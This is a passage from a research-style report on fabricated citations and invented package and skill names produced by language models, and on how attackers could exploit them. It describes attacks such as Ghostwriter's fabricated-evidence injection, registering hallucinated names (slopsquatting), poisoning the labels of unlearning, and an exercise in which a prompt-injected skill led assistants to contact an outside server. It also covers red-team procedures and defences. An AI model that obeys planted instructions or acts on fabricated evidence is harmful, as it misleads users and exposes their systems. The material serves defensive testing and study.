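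| What the reader checks | Why an invented reference can pass |
|---|---|
| The author is a known expert | Models often give the names of real, prominent people |
| The journal exists | It does, but it never published the article |
| The title fits the subject | The title uses the subject's normal vocabulary |
| The year is plausible | Models nearly always keep to the years requested |
| The link works | The identifier can belong to a different paper |

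A familiar author's name is especially weak evidence that a citation is real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the author names in probably invented citations to real researchers where they could. Those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes an invented reference that lists nine engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and page numbers. Another has a working identifier that leads to a paper with a different title and authors. To catch both, a reader has to confirm that all the fields belong to the same record. Even if they do, the paper may not support the claim it is cited for.

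Models still make citation errors when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-equipped models the title and at least the first author of 931 real papers, and asked for a complete reference entry for each. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were free of errors. Some entries had a single wrong field, while others had the wrong authors, title and journal, which suggests that the model had described another work. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones.

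A model can also corrupt references that an author has already found. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the science journal PNAS retracted a commentary in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, which are catalogue numbers for biomedical papers, into formatted references, and had not checked the result. Public databases had no record of most of the dozen or so references.

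### How often models invent references

Three studies from 2026 give very different rates of fabricated citations, largely because they counted different things. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers 69,557 references from ten models. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 331,809 usable references from 13 models, all on computer science. Zhao, Tang and Qian put 144 questions to four models under five sets of instructions and got 17,443 references. The rates below are shares of the references that each model gave.

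| Study | What counted as invented | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Cite*, strict rule | No close match on title, authors and year together | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| *How LLMs Cite*, looser rule | Not even a fairly close match | 9.3% (GPT-5-mini) to 23.8% (Kimi K2.5) |
| Xu and colleagues | No real title at least 90% similar | 14.2% (DeepSeek V3.1) to 94.9% (Hunyuan A13B) |
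| Zhao, Tang and Qian, ordinary instructions | A weak match or none | 15.7% (Claude Sonnet) to 44.2% (Qwen 2.5 14B) |

Many of the references that failed the strict rule in the ten-model study are real papers. A search-equipped model looked up 75 of the fairly close matches and found that 71 were genuine. Across all ten models, 41.7% of references failed the strict rule and 17.4% failed the looser one. The lower figure is probably closer to the share of cited works that don't exist. Most of the references that failed the strict rule were garbled versions of real publications, and only 6% resembled no real publication.

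Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they counted a reference with the right title and the wrong authors as valid, and a real paper with a badly garbled title as invented. They also demanded 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in a fixed format, which gave models little room to abstain. A model's fabrication rate means little without the counting rule, as the results for the two models in both large studies show. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14.2% of its references by Xu and colleagues' count, compared with 28.9% or 14.0% under the two rules of the ten-model study. The corresponding figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 45.8%, 33.5% and 11.8%.

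Zhao, Tang and Qian avoided a yes-or-no verdict by labelling partial matches "unresolved". With ordinary instructions, between 46% and 56% of references fell into this group. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real. They could not settle the other 15. Their fabrication rates are therefore too low, and the share of references they could confirm is more useful for comparing instructions:

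| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Cite only papers from a recent period | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey several approaches | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Don't claim access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| All three constraints | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

When told to cite recent papers, the models gave dates in the right range almost every time, but very few of the papers could be confirmed. The larger studies also found that models invented references more often for recent work. In *GhostCite*, the share of invented references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. In the ten-model study, the fabrication rate was 19 percentage points higher for requests for recent work than for requests for foundational work. This is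 what one would expect from a knowledge gap.

In the ten-model study, none of the 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for sources contained a formal reference. This fits Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations makes post-trained models fabricate more of them. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from web search, but they switched it on through a third-party service that may not have activated each developer's own search tool.

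### How false references get past reviewers

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each after review by three to five experts. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 of them and identified 100 invented references in 53 papers. Ansari sorted the references by their most obvious fault. Two contained unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", which a reader could spot without specialist knowledge.

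Of the rest, 66 seemed to be entirely invented, 27 mixed real and false details, four had another paper's identifier, and one was mostly correct but had a title that didn't exist.

Of the 100 references, 33 had an identifier that led to an unrelated paper, counting both main and secondary faults. Ansari also reports that every reference was deceptive in more than one way, but this was inevitable because the method gave each one a main and a secondary category.

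Of the 53 papers, 49 contained only one or two invented references, which spot checks rarely catch. If one reference in a list of 50 is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of picking it. Many reviewers don't look up any. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample was small, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

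Authors who check their references can still miss a fabricated one. The health AI researcher Maxim Topaz told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had deliberately checked all of its references. The chatbot had added a false one, which only the journal's editor caught.

Topaz later led an audit of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in the same archive for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

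Differences in method explain much of the gap. Topaz's team looked for individual references it could identify as fabricated, so it probably missed many. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how much the share of untraceable titles had risen since before ChatGPT. This increase includes fabrications nobody has identified, but it would also include the effect of any other change that made references harder to trace. They projected 146,932 invented references for 2025 across PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review), using data that ended in August.

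Invented references remain a small share of the total, between 0.21% and 1.91% in August 2025, depending on the collection. But both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, and smaller studies also found increases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in those of 2026. Xu and colleagues found untraceable or seriously wrong references in 1.61% of the AI and security papers they checked from 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. That average includes years before ChatGPT, so models can't be responsible for all such errors.

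### From a published error to a source

Once an invented reference is in a manuscript, later checks usually don't remove it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to the preprint site arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. When Topaz's team did its audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

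Search tools can then make the reference look real. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for a reference in a 2024 security paper. No copy of the work seemed to exist, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal, but anyone who searched for the title would find an entry with several citations. The researchers suspect that the work may be a restricted document rather than an invention.

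Zhao, Wang and colleagues' tool for detecting fabricated citations accepted an otherwise untraceable reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This rule avoids rejecting obscure but real works, but it would also accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

Citation errors can spread widely through copying. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited one real paper under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations under that title. The error probably came from a faulty "cite" button on a peer-review website, not from a model.

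Ansari traced one of the fabricated NeurIPS citations to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari concludes that a model learned the false reference from its training text. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the preprint themselves, or used an AI tool that found it by searching. In any of these cases, the correction came too late to keep the reference out of the NeurIPS paper. None of these studies followed an invented reference all the way into a search-equipped model's answer, although each step has happened separately.

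### Citations supplied to a model

An attacker can supply a fabricated citation in the prompt instead of relying on the model to invent one. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tests the effect of citations in prompts using AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts about claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, giving four combinations of about 55,000 prompts each. The researchers also presented every claim without a citation for comparison.

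They tested seven models, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts. Another model, which had the right answers, judged whether each response was a hallucination. Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points:

| Model | Rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise compared with no citation (points) | Rate on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
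| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fell |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | Hardly changed |

The three models whose errors on true claims rose the most also made fewer errors on false claims, as if a dubious citation made them more likely to reject any claim it came with. For these models, that explains the pattern better than the pressure of authority, which is how Khurana and colleagues explain the errors on true claims. A model that followed a citation supporting a true claim should have become more likely to accept the claim. Some responses may have objected to the citation rather than to the claim.

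Fabrication accounts for only part of the effect. Real citations also raised hallucination on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini. However, many of these citations were unrelated to the claim. Half of all citations came from a different field, and the "real" ones for general-knowledge claims used details from works on science, law and medicine.

The paper also states that true claims with fabricated citations produced the highest hallucination rate in every model, but its own figures show two exceptions. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 42.2% of false claims that had no citation, and DeepSeek V3.2 on 19.4%, both higher than their rates in the table.

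General knowledge was the most vulnerable field, with rates on true claims reaching 77.9% for Llama. Legal claims were the most robust, and their rates often rose too little to distinguish from chance. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive format of legal citations makes models more careful. They also point to low starting rates, but a low rate has more room to rise. The legal claims were statements about court rulings, so the result doesn't show that a model would recognize an invented court case.

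The journal's prestige made almost no difference to hallucination rates, which varied by at most 3.7 points across four tiers of journals, in no consistent order. An attacker would apparently gain nothing by putting a famous journal's name on a fabricated study.

### Trusting a source and agreeing with a user

A plain statement that a source is reliable can have a much stronger effect. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a verified source had given a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In the five open models, a firm claim of verification worked better than a hedged suggestion.

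These results seem to conflict with AuthorityBench, where fabricated citations made some models less likely to accept a false claim. Differences between the tests could explain this. Kumar and Chopra's note named no author or journal that a model might find suspicious, and it came with a short question rather than a full claim. They also counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Nobody has tested whether a vague assurance persuades models more than a detailed reference does.

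Developers already try to stop models from agreeing with whatever a user says. To test whether this also protects against false sources, Kumar and Chopra compared the note with a message in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The source influenced most of the models more than the user did.

They then looked for a pattern of internal activity linked to each kind of message and removed it. In the model Qwen3.5, removing the "source" pattern reduced agreement with the false source by 69.6 percentage points and with the mistaken user by only 16.8. Removing the "user" pattern reduced agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. Two other open models gave similar results, but in a fourth the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. A model that has learned not to agree with mistaken users may therefore still agree with a false search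 result.

The experiments began with the false statement already in the prompt, so they don't show how often an attacker could get it there. Other researchers have used citations to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

### Fabricated evidence and a model's stated views

False evidence can also change the opinions a model expresses. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ghostwriter, an attack that presents a misleading opinion as a research finding and places it in text that a chatbot reads along with the user's question. The opinions included stereotypes and false claims about medicine, politics and brands.

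A judge model scored how far each answer supported the opinion, from 1 (contradicts it) to 10 (fully agrees). The attack raised average scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 from between 1.1 and 3.6, depending on the topic, to between 5.5 and 9.8. Newer models with separate safety filters, including GPT-5.4, resisted the attack better, but not completely. A detection model with a policy written for this attack caught 80.5% of cases.

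These scores can't be attributed to the fabricated evidence alone, because the inserted text also included instructions for using it. In that respect the attack resembles a prompt injection. Omar and colleagues planted clinical details without such instructions, and models still elaborated on them.

The attacker also needs a way to insert the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run a third-party chatbot service, use an insider at the company, or plant the text in web pages and documents that the model retrieves. An ordinary outsider could use only the last method. In the main experiments, the researchers added the text to the user's question themselves.

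### Whether an attacker could take over an invented reference

An attacker could combine the two problems by finding a reference that models invent and publishing a document to match it. A search for the title would then appear to confirm the citation. No documented case of this attack is known.

Exploiting invented references would probably be harder than slopsquatting, because they recur less consistently than invented package names. Xu and colleagues compared the references that models gave when they repeated a request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average consistency of real references reached 0.58 in the best model, while that of invented ones never exceeded 0.23. In the ten-model study, the strict rule confirmed 88.9% of references that a model gave in at least two of three runs, but only 28.6% of those it gave once. It also confirmed 95.6% of titles that three or more models gave. An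 attacker who looks for references that models repeat will therefore find mostly real papers.

An outsider also can't reproduce every field of an invented citation. An invented DOI usually begins with a real publisher's number, and only that publisher can register the DOI. The journal's list of articles would not include the outsider's document. A reader who checked every field would discover the fraud, but one who searched only for the title might not.

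It is also less clear what an attacker gains from an invented citation than from an invented package. A false study can do harm only if a person believes it or an agent follows instructions hidden in it, and an attacker can publish one under any title. Making the study match a reference that a model invented would help mainly against people who check what a chatbot tells them.

Fabricated references that authors have already copied into several papers would make better targets. Like the package name react-codeshift, they can persist even if no model generates them again, and an attacker could find them by searching published reference lists.

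The closest reported case involves invented authors. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records in academic databases crediting works to people who appear to be fictitious. Two of the names have also appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and the heroes of thrillers. The article doesn't show that anyone published a work to match a reference that a model had invented.

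## How red teams measure these failures

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. To test for hallucination, a red team tries to make a model or agent invent something, then checks whether an outsider could exploit the invention and whether the agent would act on it.

Published procedures give more detail on how to provoke these failures than on how to score them. A team can get quite different hallucination rates from the same responses, depending on what it counts and how it decides that a name doesn't exist.

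### The Cloud Security Alliance's procedure

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) came out in May 2025. The alliance, an industry group, produced it with contributors from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security risks. Huang (2025), the lead author, divides threats to agents into 12 categories. One is hallucination exploitation, which has seven tests:

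| Test | What testers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Induced hallucination | Give the agent ambiguous, conflicting or incomplete data, or put it under time pressure | Whether it fills the gaps with inventions, and whether the logs record them |
| Hallucination chain | Use an invented output from one task or agent as the input to another | Whether the error spreads, and whether further hallucinations can suspend a safeguard |
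| Decision manipulation | Insert invented information that conflicts with reliable data | Which of the two the agent acts on |
| Output verification | Introduce implausible outputs and vary the confidence needed to accept them | Whether the agent checks them against outside sources |
| Monitoring | Provoke rare kinds of hallucination | Whether the system raises an alert, and how much delay the monitoring adds |
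| Protective measures | Disrupt a decision with hallucinated output | Whether the system refers the decision to a person or switches to a safe fallback |
| Context-specific exploitation | Write realistic false scenarios for the agent's own field | Whether it checks them against established knowledge |

A team could use the chain test to check whether an agent installs a file because another agent has falsely reported a clean scan. The single-agent experiments on invented tool results could not measure this.

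Huang sets no pass mark for any of the seven tests and defines no hallucination rate, so two teams could follow the same steps and get results that can't be compared. The only quantity in the tests is a suggestion to generate thousands of inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones. The tests also don't check whether an outsider could register an invented name, so a team interested in slopsquatting has to add that step. Huang acknowledges that some of the guide's methods are emerging practices rather than established standards.

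### How garak decides that a package is invented

garak is an open-source program that sends test prompts to a model and scores the responses. A part called a probe supplies the prompts, and a part called a detector does the scoring. The garak probes for package hallucination try to make a model write code that uses nonexistent packages. They cover Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust, Dart, Perl and Raku.

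The detector checks each package that the code tries to load against a stored list of real packages. For Python, it also accepts the modules that come with the language. Any other name counts as invented. Each response scores 0 if the detector finds no invented packages and 1 if it finds at least one, so the results count responses rather than individual names.

The lists for Python, JavaScript and Ruby are snapshots from 31 October 2024, the one for Rust is from March 2025, and the other three are from August 2025. If a newer model correctly recommends a Python package that first appeared in 2025, the detector will count it as invented. Garak's developers warn about such false alarms and about the opposite error, in which the detector misses an invented name because somebody has since published a package under it.

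Registration dates can help with the second problem. A garak package list on Hugging Face (2024), a site for sharing models and data, records when each package first appeared. The detector has an optional cutoff date, which should let a tester ignore packages that appeared after the model's training data ended. A name that somebody squatted after the cutoff would still count as invented.

Testers should also record which list they used, because the documentation is inconsistent about the default. The introduction dates the default Python list to December 2021, while the settings name the one from October 2024. With the older list, the detector would treat real packages first published in the almost three years between those dates as invented.

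The documentation doesn't mention a correction for packages that programmers import under a different name. The detector may therefore flag correct code, an error that mattered a great deal in Churilov's study.

### How MITRE ATLAS and OWASP classify the problem

MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, ATLAS, splits the attack into two entries. It lists "Discover LLM Hallucinations" under the tactic of Discovery and "Publish Hallucinated Entities" under Resource Development, which covers an attacker's preparations. The Discovery label could mislead defenders because that tactic mostly involves exploring a victim's systems. An attacker can instead find invented names by questioning a public model, which leaves no trace on the victim's network.

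ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" is the next level, and "Realized" means attackers have used the technique in real incidents. In the July 2026 data, MITRE ATLAS (2026) rates both hallucination entries "Demonstrated".

MITRE last changed those entries on 27 May 2026, shortly before Unit 42 reported that attackers were using phantom domains. Their rating still seems right, since Unit 42 could not show that any attacker got a domain name from a model. A broader ATLAS entry, "Stage Capabilities", mentions hallucinated names and is rated "Realized". But it covers many ways of putting attack material online, so its rating doesn't show that attackers have exploited hallucinated names.

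ATLAS classifies attacks but doesn't explain how to test for them. MITRE (2026) is also developing scripted attack simulations, and its initial scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots.

OWASP's ranking of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes misinformation, the category that covers hallucination. According to SC Media, misinformation is seventh in the 2026 edition. The security company Invicti notes that it was previously ninth and would rank much higher based on real incidents. *Misinformation (LLM09)*, AI Posture Check's summary of the earlier entry, gives the example of an attacker registering an npm package that a coding assistant invented.

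A full attack can fall into several OWASP categories. The invented name is misinformation, the malicious package is a supply chain risk, and an agent that installs it without asking has what OWASP calls excessive agency. A company that files each incident under only one category could undercount these attacks.

The garak probes carry the OWASP tags "llm09" and "llm02", which follow an older edition of the list. In the 2026 edition, the ninth entry covers weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which applications use to store and search text. A tester who matches the old tags to the new list would report invented packages under the wrong risk.

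### What to count

Suppose a red team collects 1,000 responses containing 2,500 mentions of packages. Of these mentions, 100 are of invented packages, spread across 70 responses. The responses contain 800 distinct package names, 40 of them invented. The team then runs further tests, which supply the last four rows of the table.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per mention | Invented mentions ÷ all mentions | 100 ÷ 2,500 = 4% |
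| Rate per response | Responses with at least one invention ÷ all responses | 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% |
| Rate per distinct name | Distinct invented names ÷ all distinct names | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Persistence | Repeats of a prompt that return the same invented name ÷ all repeats | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Overlap between two models | Invented names they share ÷ all names that either invents | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Coverage of *n* names | Invented mentions that match the *n* registered names ÷ all invented mentions | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% for five names |
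| End-to-end success | Trials in which the agent fetched the resource and did what the attacker wanted ÷ all trials | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

The first three rates are all correct, but they measure different things. A user who wants to know how often an answer will contain an invented package needs the rate per response. It is higher than the rate per mention because a response names 2.5 packages on average, and a single invented one is enough for the response to count. The rate per distinct name is higher than the rate per mention because invented names recur less often than real ones. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience differs from all three because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly.

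Testers should report how many invented names recur at each rate, because an average can hide how much persistence varies from name to name. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts ten times, most of the invented names came back either every time or never. An average of around 50% would wrongly suggest that a typical name came back half the time. Ten repeats may also be too few, since a name that appears in 10% of answers has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten tries.

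The overlap between two models is the share of all the names they invent that both of them invent. If one model invents 40 names, another invents 60, and 20 appear on both lists, they have invented 80 different names and the overlap is 25%, even though half of the first model's inventions would also reach users of the second. Among the five models that Churilov tested, the average overlap between two models was 22%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, with 344 names in common out of 1,005 (34%). This measure gives equal weight to names that models invent rarely and names they invent often.

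Coverage accounts for how often the model invents each name. In the example, an attacker who registers the five most common invented names matches 45 of the 100 invented mentions. As with the invented skills, the estimate is fair only if the team measures coverage on prompts that it didn't use to choose the names. The team should also leave out names that an outsider can't register.

A red team can measure end-to-end success by placing a harmless resource under a name that models often invent, then giving 100 agents a request that often leads to that name. Suppose half of the agents fetch the resource, and 40% of those execute it. The end-to-end success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. With 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%.

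The 20% applies only to requests of that kind. If one in 200 ordinary requests were similar, the attack would succeed in about 0.1% of ordinary requests. Reporting how often an agent fetches the wrong resource separately from how often it then executes it also shows at which stage a defence would help.

### How better checks changed Churilov's results

The earlier versions of Churilov's study overstated the hallucination rates because they counted many real or unusable names as invented. They checked names against package lists from 2025, although the models answered in April 2026. They also treated the name in an import statement as the package name.

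For version 4, Churilov checked the live registries in November 2026. He queried each registry through two different services, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if both services showed it as missing in both rounds. If they disagreed, he left the name out of the results.

A live registry check alone would have counted an invented name as real if somebody had registered it after the model produced it. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. This kept 25 names in the count that a simple lookup would have removed.

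He used a public table that matches import names to their packages to remove correct import names from the check. He kept any name that a model had also told users to install, because an installer would fetch whatever was registered under that exact name.

The corrections removed 1,592 of the 7,955 mentions that the earlier method counted as invented, or about a fifth. Adding up the figures for the five models gives the following reasons:

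| Reason for removal | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 57% |
| Name that no registry would accept | 305 | 19% |
| Package that already existed when the model answered | 299 | 19% |
| Unclear whether the package existed | 75 | 5% |
| Other | 7 | Less than 1% |

The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 4.62% to 3.63% of mentions, and the rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 6.10% to 5.02%.

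Only 54 distinct names were correct import names, but models used them so often that they caused more than half of the drop. Counting distinct names would have made this error look minor. By that count, most false alarms (696 of the 1,163 names that Churilov removed) were fragments that the extraction program had mistaken for packages, such as file paths and template placeholders.

Mistaking import names for hallucinations also overstated how many invented names the models shared. When several models write the same correct import statement, a faulty check counts it as the same hallucination in each. Of the 121 Python names that all five models appeared to have invented, 26 came only from correct code.

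The published number of shared names fell from 127 to 104. But Churilov could not reproduce the 127 from his stored data, which gave 139 under the old method. The better checks therefore removed 35 of those 139 names, or about a quarter.

The main comparisons between models and languages still held, but Churilov withdrew one explanation. He had partly attributed Haiku's low rate to an extended thinking mode, then found that his program had never switched it on.

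He wrote down his definitions and analysis plan before checking the registries, which made it harder to choose rules that favoured a particular result. But he kept the plan in a private repository on his own computer, so readers have to trust his dates. He also published a log of 20 later changes, 13 of them made before the first live check.

### Other conditions that affect the result

Refusals can make a model look safer than it is. If the model in the invented example declined 200 of the 1,000 prompts, its rate would be 7% across all responses but 8.75% across those that contained an answer. Testers should report both figures. They should also separate deliberate abstentions from empty or broken responses, which Churilov counted together. He ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so its high refusal rate may not hold at other settings.

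The choice of prompts can affect the measured hallucination rate as much as the choice of model, as the gap between Churilov's two sources of questions showed. A team that mixes ordinary questions with deliberately difficult ones gets a rate that measures neither everyday risk nor what an attacker could find, unless the team knows how common each kind of question is.

A model can change without notice, because companies often offer it under a general name and decide which version answers. Churilov requested "deepseek-chat", which was officially DeepSeek V3.2 at the time. But some responses carried the label of a newer model, V4 Flash, so he can't be certain which version he tested. A team that saves the date and version label of each response can at least detect such a change. It can also run the same prompts again after an update and compare the results to find out whether the update made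 the model safer.

Web access can also change the result, so a team should test an agent with the same access it will have in use and confirm from the logs that each search worked. Search can spoil the test if the agent finds a published list of invented names or the team's own placeholder.

Old test prompts, such as those that Churilov reused, may have entered a model's training data. To check, a team could write new questions of similar difficulty and keep them private, which includes keeping them out of any service that may train on users' prompts. If the model does much better on the public questions, they were probably in its training data.

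### Testing without harming anyone

A red team can measure how often a model invents names without registering any of them. To test what an agent does after inventing a name, the team can set up a private copy of a registry on an isolated computer and add a harmless package under that name. The agent can then install the package, but nobody else can download it.

The test computer should contain only fake passwords and access keys, and should be able to connect only to the servers the test needs. The package can write a line to a log to show that it ran. A team that needs a public placeholder can keep the hostile instructions on its own machine, as Spira and colleagues did.

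Putting the attack itself online can affect strangers. MITRE ATLAS records an exercise from January 2026 in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill containing a prompt injection to a public registry. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it, and their assistants had contacted O'Reilly's server. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but an attacker could have taken over their computers.

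An empty public placeholder keeps attackers from taking the name, but only while the researcher controls the account. It also makes the invented name look real to anyone who checks the registry. The package's description should therefore say that it is a security placeholder and that nobody needs to install it.

Researchers who find names that outsiders could register should tell the registries before publishing the names. When Churilov sent PyPI his original list, its security team found that existing rules blocked many of the names but left 41 open to registration. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support page directed him to a bug bounty programme unsuitable for academic findings, so he gave the npm names to Socket instead.

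Churilov's accidental leak shows how hard it is to withdraw a list once it is public. He discovered the mistake in July and deleted the folder in August, but the list remained in the repository's history until November. By then someone else had made a public copy, which still contains the list. Keeping such lists out of any repository meant for publication would avoid this. Version 4 prints only invented names that outsiders can't register, and Churilov shares the raw model responses only with verified researchers.

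## Defences and what they cost

Defenders can interrupt an attack at five points: when a model invents a name, when an agent or developer selects it, when an attacker registers it, when software fetches what the attacker published, and when the attacker's code or instructions run. Most published tests measured only whether a defence made models name fewer things that don't exist. A defence can do well in such a test and still fail to stop an attack that uses a registered name, because that name now exists.

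| Step | Defence | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Adaptive unlearning | Extra training | Suppresses inventions, but attackers can corrupt its labels |
| Invention | Retrieval from a catalogue | Index upkeep, longer prompts | Large drop in inventions, in a test without squatted skills |
| Selection | Self-checks and voting | Loss of many real names | Self-checks barely beat chance |
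| Selection | Existence check plus package history | False alarms about new packages | Small tests, none with a convincing squatted package |
| Selection | Web search | Time, and searches that fail | Large difference in coding agents, in a test without a squatted copy |
| Registration | Blocked and reserved names | Fewer names for real projects | Existing rules stop some known inventions |
| Registration | Monitoring of predicted names | Checking harmless registrations | Found several malicious domains |
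| Fetching | Waiting periods and approved lists | Delays and review work | Untested in these studies |
| Execution | Isolation and limited access | Fewer tasks the agent can do | Mixed results against hostile skills |
| Execution | Human approval | Interruptions | No measurements of what users approve |
| Execution | Signed tool receipts | Changes to the integration layer | Aimed at invented results, not squatted names |

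### Training a model to avoid invented names

Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs. Spracklen and three colleagues have used a version called adaptive unlearning to suppress invented package names. As Churilov summarizes it, the method labels each name a model produces as valid if the registry contains it and as invented if not.

The method labels names automatically, but outsiders can influence the labels. Suppose a model often recommends a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker registers the name before training starts. The method then labels the name valid because it is in the registry, so training doesn't correct the model's habit or even strengthens it. Spracklen and his colleagues describe this weakness themselves and call it oracle poisoning, where the "oracle" is whatever supplies the labels.

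Without a deliberate attack, few labels would be wrong, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names Churilov studied within six months. An attacker who knew a developer used this method could do more harm by registering the names the model repeats most often. The developer could defend against this by treating a name as invented if its package appeared only after the model first suggested it.

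Sometimes a fix takes almost no effort. When Spira and colleagues reworded ClawHub's installation guide, models got fewer skill names wrong. But the new wording corrects only one kind of error in one catalogue.

### Giving the model real names to choose from

Yuan and colleagues tested retrieval on four open models with 2,000 requests for skills. For each request, their software searched an index of real skills by meaning, listed the ten closest in the prompt and told the model to recommend only from that list. They also tested self-refinement, in which a model receives its own answer back and removes any name it can't verify.

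The table's first three columns of figures show the share of recommended names that were invented. The last two show how often the model named the right skill when one existed.

| Model | Invented, no defence | Invented, retrieval | Invented, self-refinement | Right skill, no defence | Right skill, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 65.0% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
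| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Average | 40.8% | 3.2% | 33.2% | 10.3% | 13.6% |

With retrieval, even the best model named the right skill only 16% of the time. But the paper's results don't support its claim that retrieval "crippled the agent's usefulness". The two weaker models improved a lot, the two stronger ones got worse, and the average rose slightly. The share of requests for which the models named no skill fell from 73.9% to 68.0% with retrieval, so they did not become safer by answering less often. All four were poor at finding the right skill, with or without the defence.

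Self-refinement worked mostly by causing models to recommend nothing. The share of requests without a recommendation rose to 87.4% on average and to 99.3% for Ministral, and 65% of the few names Ministral still gave were invented. Adding self-refinement to retrieval lowered the average invention rate only from 3.2% to 2.7%, while raising the share of requests without a recommendation from 68.0% to 79.4%.

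Retrieval requires somebody to keep the index up to date, and it makes every prompt longer and more expensive. Its main weakness is that a squatted skill can enter the index like any other. An attacker who writes a suitable description may get the skill into the ten closest matches, and this test would have counted it as real. Yuan and colleagues recommend retrieving only from an authenticated index. That would help if skill registries vetted their publishers, but few do.

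### Asking models whether a name is real

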